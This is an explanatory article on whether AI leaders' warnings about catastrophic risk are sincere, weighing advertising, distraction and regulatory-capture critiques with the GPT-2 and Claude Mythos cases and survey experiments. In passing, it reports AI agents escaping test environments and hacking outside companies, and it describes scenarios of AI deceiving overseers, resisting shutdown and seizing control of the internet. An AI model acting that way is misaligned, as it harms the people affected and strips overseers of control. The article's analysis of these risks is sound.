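# Are warnings about AI risk believed? How journalists, investors and the public judge their sincerity

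## What does it mean to call a warning about AI sincere?

Many people who build artificial intelligence (AI) say publicly that it could cause a catastrophe. In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development of the technology they sell, as Berkowitz reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026).

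Some listeners hear honest fear in these warnings, while others suspect an ulterior motive. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report that critics think the two companies are hyping their products to raise their valuations and inviting regulation that would benefit only the firms already in the lead. Some also suspect that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI does now.

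A warning is sincere if the person who gives it believes it. A sincere speaker can still be wrong or make money from the warning.

AI risk is the possibility that AI causes serious harm, from misuse and accidents up to human extinction. The narrower term existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ended. A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, builds the most capable AI models. AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing these harms. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intended.

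### Who warns, and of what

The heads of frontier AI companies get the most attention. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI repeatedly warned about AI in 2026, and Elon Musk, who has his own AI business, agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*.

Their employees warn too. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports on "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that staff of the leading companies published in July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, in case the world ever needs them. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

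Some people resign from AI companies before warning about the technology. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. Other warnings come from academics who never worked for a frontier company, such as Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and from campaigners at nonprofits, who have organised most of the open letters.

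These groups overlap a good deal. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Amodei signed the employees' statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026 while saying he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) unless alignment improves. So a listener who wants to ignore "the industry" has to decide whom that covers, and professors with no AI model to sell signed the same texts.

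The harms they have in mind also differ. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes "doom" as a catch-all. One fear is that somebody will misuse AI to design a biological weapon, launch a cyberattack or cripple infrastructure. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down. The version that worries researchers most starts with recursive self-improvement, where AI systems design their own successors faster than people can follow. Job loss is a separate, nonlethal harm. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) lists mass unemployment and loss of freedom among the dangers that concerned signatories of a 2025 appeal.

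More than one of these routes could lead to extinction. A criminal might use AI to create and spread a disease that kills most people, or a system beyond human control might do something as bad on its own. This makes the odds that people quote hard to compare. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

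### From Turing to the slowdown calls

The worry is older than any of the companies.

- In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that AI would eventually take control from humans, and less than a decade later Norbert Wiener, another mathematician, warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from seeking their own objectives, as Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, recalls.
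- In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, citing the danger of misuse.
- In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and in May company heads and scientists signed the statement on extinction.
- In June 2026, two months after it had revealed the hacking abilities of its unreleased model Claude Mythos, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.
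- In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked outside companies, and a week later the employees published "Pacing the Frontier".
- In September 2026 Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace, within days of Coxon's resignation.
- On 30 November 2026 Altman asked for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, and Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next model.

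Turing and Wiener had no AI company to promote, so marketing can't explain where the warning came from, though it might explain why a chief executive repeats it in 2026.

People constantly cite the two appeals of 2023 in arguments about sincerity, and often confuse them. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), known as the pause letter, dates from 22 March and has 31,810 signatures. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. They worried about propaganda, job losses and nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They also cited OpenAI's statement that at some point the most advanced projects should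 agree to limit the growth of computing power behind new models, and wrote that "that point is now".

The Los Angeles Times noted that no executives of the major AI companies backed that letter. Musk did sign it, and reporters soon learned that he was backing a competitor to ChatGPT.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, is a single sentence. It calls mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same scale. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, but the leaders of Meta did not. The organisers explained in the preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text would let them see how many others shared their concern.

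The May statement did not commit its signatories to do anything. That is probably part of the reason company heads could sign it two months after not signing the pause letter. Their signatures fit two explanations equally well. They may have believed in the danger but thought a six-month pause would be useless against it, or they may have liked a warning that required nothing of them.

The most demanding appeal came in the autumn of 2025, when the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. According to the Center for AI Safety, the signatories included religious leaders, politicians of the left and right, and five Nobel laureates.

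### Makers who call their own product dangerous

Companies do not normally warn that their own products could destroy humanity. VandeHei and Allen thought "unprecedented" too weak a word for such warnings from some of the fastest-growing companies in history. Axios compared them to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that there is a one-in-ten chance the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not yet know how to make it safe.

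*What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) draws on the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s real airlines followed unwritten rules to keep any hint of danger out of their advertisements. They showed no mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because each might make a reader think of a crash. Pan Am broke these rules in the 1980s, when it responded to a wave of hijacking and bomb threats by advertising its security. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. After that, according to the aviation security expert Glen Winn, the whole industry stopped using the word "safe". Airlines avoid the subject only in advertising, since the law requires them to explain emergencies to everyone on board.

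Anthropic, by contrast, ran a television advertisement about the danger. It opened on a burning house and moved on to rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether people can trust AI. Altman said he had thought it was satire. Gioino thinks this sort of talk reassures engineers, corporate buyers and investors, who see it as a sign of diligence, but puts off the general public, who conclude that all AI companies are dangerous. She offers no measurements of the advertisement's effect.

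The atomic bomb is the usual precedent for makers who did warn. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that people needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists were having before the bomb existed. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, pointed readers to the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, both from the summer of 1945. In the report, scientists on the American bomb project argued against a surprise attack on Japan and predicted an arms race. In the petition, the physicist Leo Szilárd and dozens of colleagues urged President Truman not to use the bomb before giving Japan a chance to surrender on stated terms.

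The precedent shows that people can build a dangerous thing and honestly fear it. It's a weaker guide to whether company heads are sincere. The physicists worked for a government at war, had no customers or shareholders, and wrote in secret, so nobody had much reason to suspect them of advertising. An AI company's employees are perhaps in a position closer to Szilárd's than their chief executive is, although many of them are paid partly in shares.

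### Four questions about one warning

A warning is sincere if the person giving it believes it, whether or not it is true or profitable. Suppose a man who sells flood barriers in a river town misreads a gauge, believes the river will flood that night and warns everyone. He sells all his stock, but the river stays low. A year later he expects no flood but repeats the warning to sell more barriers, and this time the river floods. Only the first warning was sincere, even though it turned out to be false. Both warnings made him money, so a neighbour who looked only at his takings could not tell which one he believed.

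With AI, too, whether a speaker believes a warning is a separate question from whether the speaker gains from it, whether it is true and whether the speaker acts on it.

Outsiders have to infer what someone believes. Hubinger claimed the belief directly in a September 2026 post, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Coxon had just written that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and admit to more fear in private. VandeHei and Allen offer some support for this account. They talked with dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them "increasingly spooked". Such conversations are better evidence of belief than a press release, though people who talk to reporters know their words may be published.

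Outsiders can more easily see what a speaker stands to gain. Hubinger posted while Anthropic was preparing to offer shares to the public, a step that could value the company at $2 trillion, according to Axios. Coxon had insisted that the fear was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, sees a false choice between real fear and marketing. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, he argues that both the risks and the rewards can be real, and that doomsday talk helps to sell the technology "intentional or not". His argument doesn't depend on anyone lying, and it gives no reason to think the warnings are false.

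People often slide from asking whether a warning is true to asking whom it benefits. In September 2026 the news site Zeteo published two essays as opposing sides of the debate. Nate Soares, an AI researcher, argued that the threat to humanity is real. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, answered that stories of rogue AI generate press and impress investors. A reader can accept both claims. The two writers disagree only where Marx adds that the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves.

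Whether a warning is true depends on the facts and on which harm the speaker meant. Some misuse has already happened. In 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. For loss of control, there have been early incidents such as OpenAI's escaped agents, although some observers pointed out that people had switched off certain guardrails beforehand. Veiga reported that on 12 September 2026 Amodei warned that large numbers of AI agents acting together might seize control of the internet within six to twelve months, unless developers gave safeguards more time. Because this warning is hedged and conditional, it would not quite be refuted if that period passed without a takeover. On the larger danger, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Veiga cites, judged that current systems could not yet bring about a loss of control, and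 called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

The remaining way to judge sincerity is by conduct. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, states the common complaint that AI leaders call the technology potentially catastrophic while racing to make it more powerful. Some actions count against this complaint. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that OpenAI paused training in September after a model broke out of its test environment, and that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei had earlier called for 60 days, though he said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei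 outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

Someone who fails to act on a warning may not believe it, but there are other explanations. "Pacing the Frontier", which was signed by employees, says that no company can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a different reason for building AI at all, which is that the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, so it matters who builds them. Both arguments suit people who want to keep building, and either could be correct. This makes the choice of fourteen days instead of sixty hard to judge as a sign of sincerity. Someone who believed the warning but feared falling behind might choose fourteen, and so might someone who wanted credit for caution while giving up little.

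## Are the warnings advertising, or a distraction from present harms?

Critics who call AI companies' warnings advertising argue that when an executive says AI could kill people, listeners infer that it must be very powerful. On this account, customers then want to use it, engineers want to work on it and investors want to own part of it, so the executive's company gains.

Critics who call the warnings a distraction argue that talk of extinction takes up the limited attention of the public, journalists and legislators. These critics say that less attention then goes to what AI is already doing to jobs, privacy, warfare, copyright and electricity supplies, and that the companies face less pressure to do anything about those harms.

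Both claims could be true without anyone lying, and both can be tested. If warnings are mainly advertising, companies should exaggerate, models they call too dangerous to release should prove fairly ordinary, and sales should rise by more than the quality of the product explains. This claim is wrong if listeners ignore the warning, or if they believe it and avoid the product. If warnings are a distraction, people who have just heard about extinction should care less about present harms. That claim is wrong if worrying about one danger makes people worry more about the others.

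### The case for suspicion

In Serazio's simple version of the advertising argument, the most valuable companies in history need to persuade investors that they sell the most powerful technology in history, and nothing could be more powerful than something that can end the human race. A manager who hears that AI might wipe out civilisation may also conclude that it is capable enough to answer office email. Serazio adds that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in AI followed the 2023 pause letter, so the letter didn't deter investors.

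He has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI. The themes he reports include efficiency and help for entrepreneurs, and he mentions advertisements in which AI organises book clubs and writes children's fan letters. These are ordinary selling points, and if fear of extinction sold AI well, companies would presumably put more of it into their paid advertisements. Anthropic's burning house looks like an exception.

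The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* relies more on timing. In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on dangers ranging from rogue AI systems to extreme concentration of wealth, and seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion. The magazine calls the essay a "pitch deck" as well as a warning. Investors who read that AI is the most consequential technology in history see an opportunity, and reading that Anthropic is the responsible developer gives them a reason to prefer it to its rivals.

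That is a fair point about how investors could read the essay, but the timing is weaker evidence. Anthropic often issues warnings and raises money, so some warnings will come shortly before a funding round by chance. Investors had also probably been negotiating a $30 billion deal for longer than seventeen days.

### Criti-hype

Critics often call the warnings "criti-hype", which *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) defines as criticism that depends on and adds to the hype around the technology it attacks. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in a 2021 essay, "You're Doing It Wrong".

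Vinsel aimed the word at critics rather than at companies. Suppose a firm sells software that it says can read people's emotions. A critic who warns that governments will use it to manipulate whole populations has accepted the firm's claim that it works. The more likely harm may be that an employer turns away good applicants because the software doesn't work. According to *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, something like this happened when the European Union was drafting its AI Act. Early drafts focused on mass emotional manipulation, until campaigners got legislators to consider the harm that emotion-reading software was actually doing.

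Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied Vinsel's idea to predictions of AI doom. By October 2026, the meaning of "criti-hype" had shifted from a mistake by critics to a trick by companies. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, uses the term for exaggerated self-criticism with which technology companies promote their own power. This newer accusation is harder to prove because it requires evidence of what the companies intend.

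Jones, too, takes seriously the risk of rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking infrastructure. But he objects that executives give round numbers without evidence and journalists repeat them, until the public can't tell whether a warning signals a real catastrophe or an approaching share sale.

Either sense of the word requires some hype, meaning a gap between what the technology can do and what people say it can do. Outsiders can look for that gap when a company declares a particular model too dangerous to release, as OpenAI did in 2019 and Anthropic did in 2026. Both companies feared that people would misuse their models, and neither said anything about the models causing human extinction.

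### GPT-2

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it could write passages that felt close to human quality, but getting a good one took a few tries, and the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

In February 2019, OpenAI published a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work. The announcement also included a hiring notice. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were among its authors.

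Some researchers thought OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as a publicity stunt. According to their theory, which Lowe (2019) set out in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, OpenAI knew that journalists would write more about a dangerous AI, so it withheld the model to get sensational stories and, as a non-profit, more donations. Lowe noted that OpenAI had given journalists access to GPT-2, evidently so that they would write about it. A former OpenAI intern, he knew some of the people involved and believed them, but conceded that everyone else had to take their word for it. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing up the hints.

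MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes a Cornell University study in which readers took GPT-2's articles for genuine news nearly as often as they did articles from the New York Times. By then Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, had built an open copy. Cohen argued that withholding the original did more to slow research on detecting fake text than to stop imitators. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, liked the idea of releasing models gradually but questioned whether this one had deserved so much fanfare.

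OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in steps and published the full model in November 2019. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives some of the reasons. In a survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version half its size that was already public, so the last step seemed to add little danger. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the fear "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, but said OpenAI learned from it to release its systems in stages.

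OpenAI was right about what GPT-2 could do but too worried about what would follow. The advertising theory predicts that sort of exaggeration, but a company that wanted only publicity would have had little reason to publish its own doubts or ask outside researchers to check how serious the danger was. OpenAI guessed wrong about how people would use a new kind of tool, and honest people often make that kind of mistake.

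The publicity made OpenAI famous. MIT Technology Review wrote that GPT-2 had "catapulted" the laboratory into the public eye. Fame may have helped OpenAI recruit and raise money later, but nobody seems to have measured this. The publicity can't have helped sales of GPT-2, which OpenAI gave away.

### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers (Quartz, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed.

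According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model without putting the model on general sale, which it had never done before. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It also promised up to $100 million of free usage.

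Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, soon cast doubt on Mythos by giving smaller, cheaper models code that Anthropic had used to demonstrate its abilities. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that all eight models spotted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* cites this result, along with the security researcher Bruce Schneier's conclusion that nobody needed Mythos to find those flaws. However, Fort's test was easier than the original task because he gave the models the relevant snippets of code, whereas Anthropic presented Mythos as having found the flaw on its own. AISLE also uses AI to find bugs, so it, like Anthropic, had a commercial interest in the answer.

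Another disappointing result came from the maintainers of curl, a code library that experts and other AI tools had already searched many times for flaws. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, written by a professional security tester, accepts this result but doesn't treat it as conclusive, because the makers of the Firefox browser and the security company Palo Alto Networks reported good results.

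The most useful evidence comes from testers outside Anthropic. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Mythos took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say how Mythos would do against a well-defended target. Mythos failed to complete a second network, but *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed both in May.

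Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), two skills that the argument had treated as one. The research group combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had judged the two models equally good from results for an early version of Mythos, or from tests so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

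The evidence is less clear for finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But companies were also spending far more on the search, partly with free credits from Anthropic, and Epoch AI thinks older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them. It thinks the main improvements are fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. Overall, it concluded that Mythos's abilities aren't just "hype".

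Anthropic may have overstated Mythos's lead in finding flaws, but its claim about exploits, which turn a flaw into an attack, held up. This counts against the prediction that a withheld model will turn out to be ordinary.

It is harder to say whether the warning helped sales. On 9 June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic began selling Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos but passes risky requests about hacking and biology to a weaker one. It cost twice as much as the company's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A cynic could say that the warnings were publicity for an expensive product, and that the $100 million of free access let some of the world's biggest software buyers sample it.

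However, Anthropic had said from the beginning that wider access would depend on building good enough safeguards. It also gave up two months of general sales of its best model while its rivals were catching up. And customers will pay more for a better model whether or not its maker warns about it. To isolate the effect of the warning, a study would have to compare Mythos with an equally capable model launched without one, and no such study seems to exist.

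### Fear and demand

The usual reply to the advertising theory is that fear repels customers and invites restrictions, so a company that only wanted to sell AI would talk about its benefits. At least one sales executive agrees. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff in an April 2026 memo that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and that OpenAI's positive message would win over time.

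Anthropic's business was still doing well, though, with its latest reported revenue running at $30 billion a year, against $25 billion for OpenAI. Dresser said that Anthropic's accounting inflated its figure by $8 billion, which would put it about $3 billion behind OpenAI. Either way, a company can warn loudly and still grow fast. But we can't tell from these totals whether the warnings caused the growth, since businesses may simply have liked the product.

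There is slightly better evidence that customers respond to a company's stance on a particular issue. Euronews (2026) reports that some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Anthropic's Claude after OpenAI signed a deal with the US Department of War in February 2026. They were reacting to the deal, and nothing suggests that predictions of extinction had drawn them to Anthropic.

The alarm over Mythos seems to have both promoted the model and drawn government scrutiny. Platformer cited reports that Trump administration officials had urged Wall Street banks to test the model internally, which was a valuable endorsement. It also cited reports that the vice-president and the treasury secretary had questioned AI executives about the security of their models before the release, and that British financial regulators were hurrying to assess the risks.

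The warnings also hurt AI companies by provoking public hostility. In April a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and Altman then asked people to tone down their rhetoric about AI. Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that AI executives had helped create the public's dislike of AI by telling people for years that it was dangerous and coming soon.

But if Anthropic frightens the public, people may turn against every AI company, while Anthropic alone gets the reputation for being careful. A warning could therefore harm the industry and still benefit the company that gives it, so the simplest reply to the advertising theory doesn't refute it. The theory is still speculative, because there is very little data on what buyers do.

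### Does extinction crowd out everything else?

In 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes the same complaint as the editorial. It calls fears of extinction "wishful worries", meaning imagined threats that overshadow urgent problems, and argues that they divert attention and resources and help the industry consolidate control.

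*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps and looks for the weak ones. One step is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. But the release of ChatGPT might have caused the investment, which might then have caused the fear. In that case, suppressing talk of the risk would not have reduced the investment. More investment also does not have to draw attention away from present harms. Companies' public statements show considerable concern about immediate harms, because those are the ones that damage their brands.

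In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

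The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be if they happened.

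The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines, compared with reading none. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. A dash means the article gives no figure.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
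| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who read the headlines about extinction thought AI more capable of causing it. If the distraction theory were right, the figures for immediate harm should be negative. Only one is, a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, and it narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Study 3, the largest of the three, was designed partly to check such results and found no drop. It wasn't an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and everyone rated all the statements about each kind of harm instead of one picked at random. In all groups, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

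These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about distraction in general. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could give them all high scores. Legislative committees and newspapers have to choose, because time or space given to superintelligence can't also go to surveillance at work. The experiments also measured reactions to a single set of headlines, while the critics are worried about years of coverage.

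*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence that the warnings don't distract individuals, but leaves open how they affect institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI overlook well-documented social and environmental harms. The early drafts of the EU's AI Act may be a small example of lawmakers starting from a speculative harm, though campaigners got them corrected. A proper test would compare the hearings, budgets and news stories devoted to each kind of harm before and after the warnings of 2023.

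*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one AI risk usually reinforces concern about others. Someone who already distrusts AI companies over jobs may be more willing to listen when a researcher talks about losing control of AI. In Study 1, extinction headlines also made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm, which fits this idea, although the effect was smaller and no longer significant in Study 3.

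Campaigners have a practical reason to discuss extinction and present harms together. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have failed to keep people mobilised, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see their own place in the story. Concern rises when the message is about job loss, damaged relationships or mental health. If they are right, someone who wants the public to act on the risk of extinction would do well to start with the present harms that the warnings supposedly distract from.

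## Are calls for regulation a way to shut out competitors?

A company can also profit from a warning if it leads to a law. If a government responds by requiring expensive safety tests, a trillion-dollar company can pay for them more easily than a startup can. Some critics therefore think that executives talk about extinction to get rules their smaller rivals can't afford. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls this the most popular cynical explanation but thinks it is clearly false.

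Regulatory capture means that a regulated industry, or its leading firms, shapes the rules to serve its own interests. Economists have studied cases in other industries, and their work gives some idea of what to look for in AI.

### Why an industry might want regulation

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation and gets it designed for its own benefit. He was disputing the assumption that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. A government can bar newcomers from a market or hold back a competing product, which no company can do by itself. In the 1930s, for example, American states limited the weight of trucks, which helped the railways. Industries often get the rules they want because a rule worth millions to each of a few companies may cost each customer only a few dollars, so the companies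 hire lobbyists while most customers never hear of the rule.

The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business and in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline).

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". A retrospective in ProMarket criticizes him for overclaiming. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of the theory. Peltzman accepts that some rules do more good than harm, but points out that they can still weaken competition. Makers of new drugs must prove to the US Food and Drug Administration that the drugs are safe and effective, and large companies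 can bear the cost far more easily than small ones. The American banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost drove many smaller banks out of the market.

A rule can have both honest and selfish supporters. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), named this kind of alliance after two groups that favoured bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists had moral reasons, while the bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups did not have to meet, and politicians could do what the bootleggers wanted while giving the Baptists' reasons. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), Yandle says that industry and labour want regulators to protect them from competition, technological change and losses.

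Also in 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money. They called the strategy "raising rivals' costs". Suppose a rule adds $1 per unit to a large company's costs and $5 per unit to those of its small rivals. If the rivals' higher costs push the market price up by $3, the large company earns $2 more on every unit it sells. It gains whenever the price rises by more than its own cost per unit does, as long as it doesn't lose too many sales.

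### What a $10 million rule costs

A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. Suppose a law makes every AI company spend $10 million a year on tests, audits and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it. A company with $50 million would spend 20%, which might be enough to close it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, deals with this problem by applying only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires those that build the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The table shows how the same threshold would change the imaginary $10 million rule.

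| Annual revenue | Share of revenue, no threshold | Share of revenue, $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |
| $499 million | 2% | 0% |
| $501 million | 2% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With the threshold, the small company pays nothing, and no company pays more than 2% of its revenue. The rule now gives the small company a $10 million advantage over the large one. Companies just above the threshold are worst off, since one that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue takes in $2 million more but owes $10 million. A slow-growing company might choose to stay small to avoid this, but an AI company that doubles its revenue every year would soon pass the threshold anyway.

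A revenue threshold doesn't protect every startup it exempts, though. A startup may build its product on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and it loses that model if a law stops a large company from releasing it. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, because a lab can raise billions from investors and train a powerful model before it sells anything.

### From Altman's licences to Trump's "HOAX"

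The accusation became prominent after Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He proposed a new federal agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Licensing is the form of regulation that most resembles the Civil Aeronautics Board, because nobody can enter the market without permission. Altman's critics mostly remember this proposal, but he also told the senators that the rules shouldn't burden small companies with requirements that only a company like OpenAI could handle.

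In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He used "Baptists" for people who sincerely believed that AI could be disastrous, and "bootleggers" for chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a few approved companies from startups and open-source software. Andreessen had his own interest in the matter, since his firm invests in startups. He said, in a remark replayed in Chicago Booth's *Can AI Even Be Regulated?*, that officials had told his firm not to fund AI startups because the government was going to control the technology completely.

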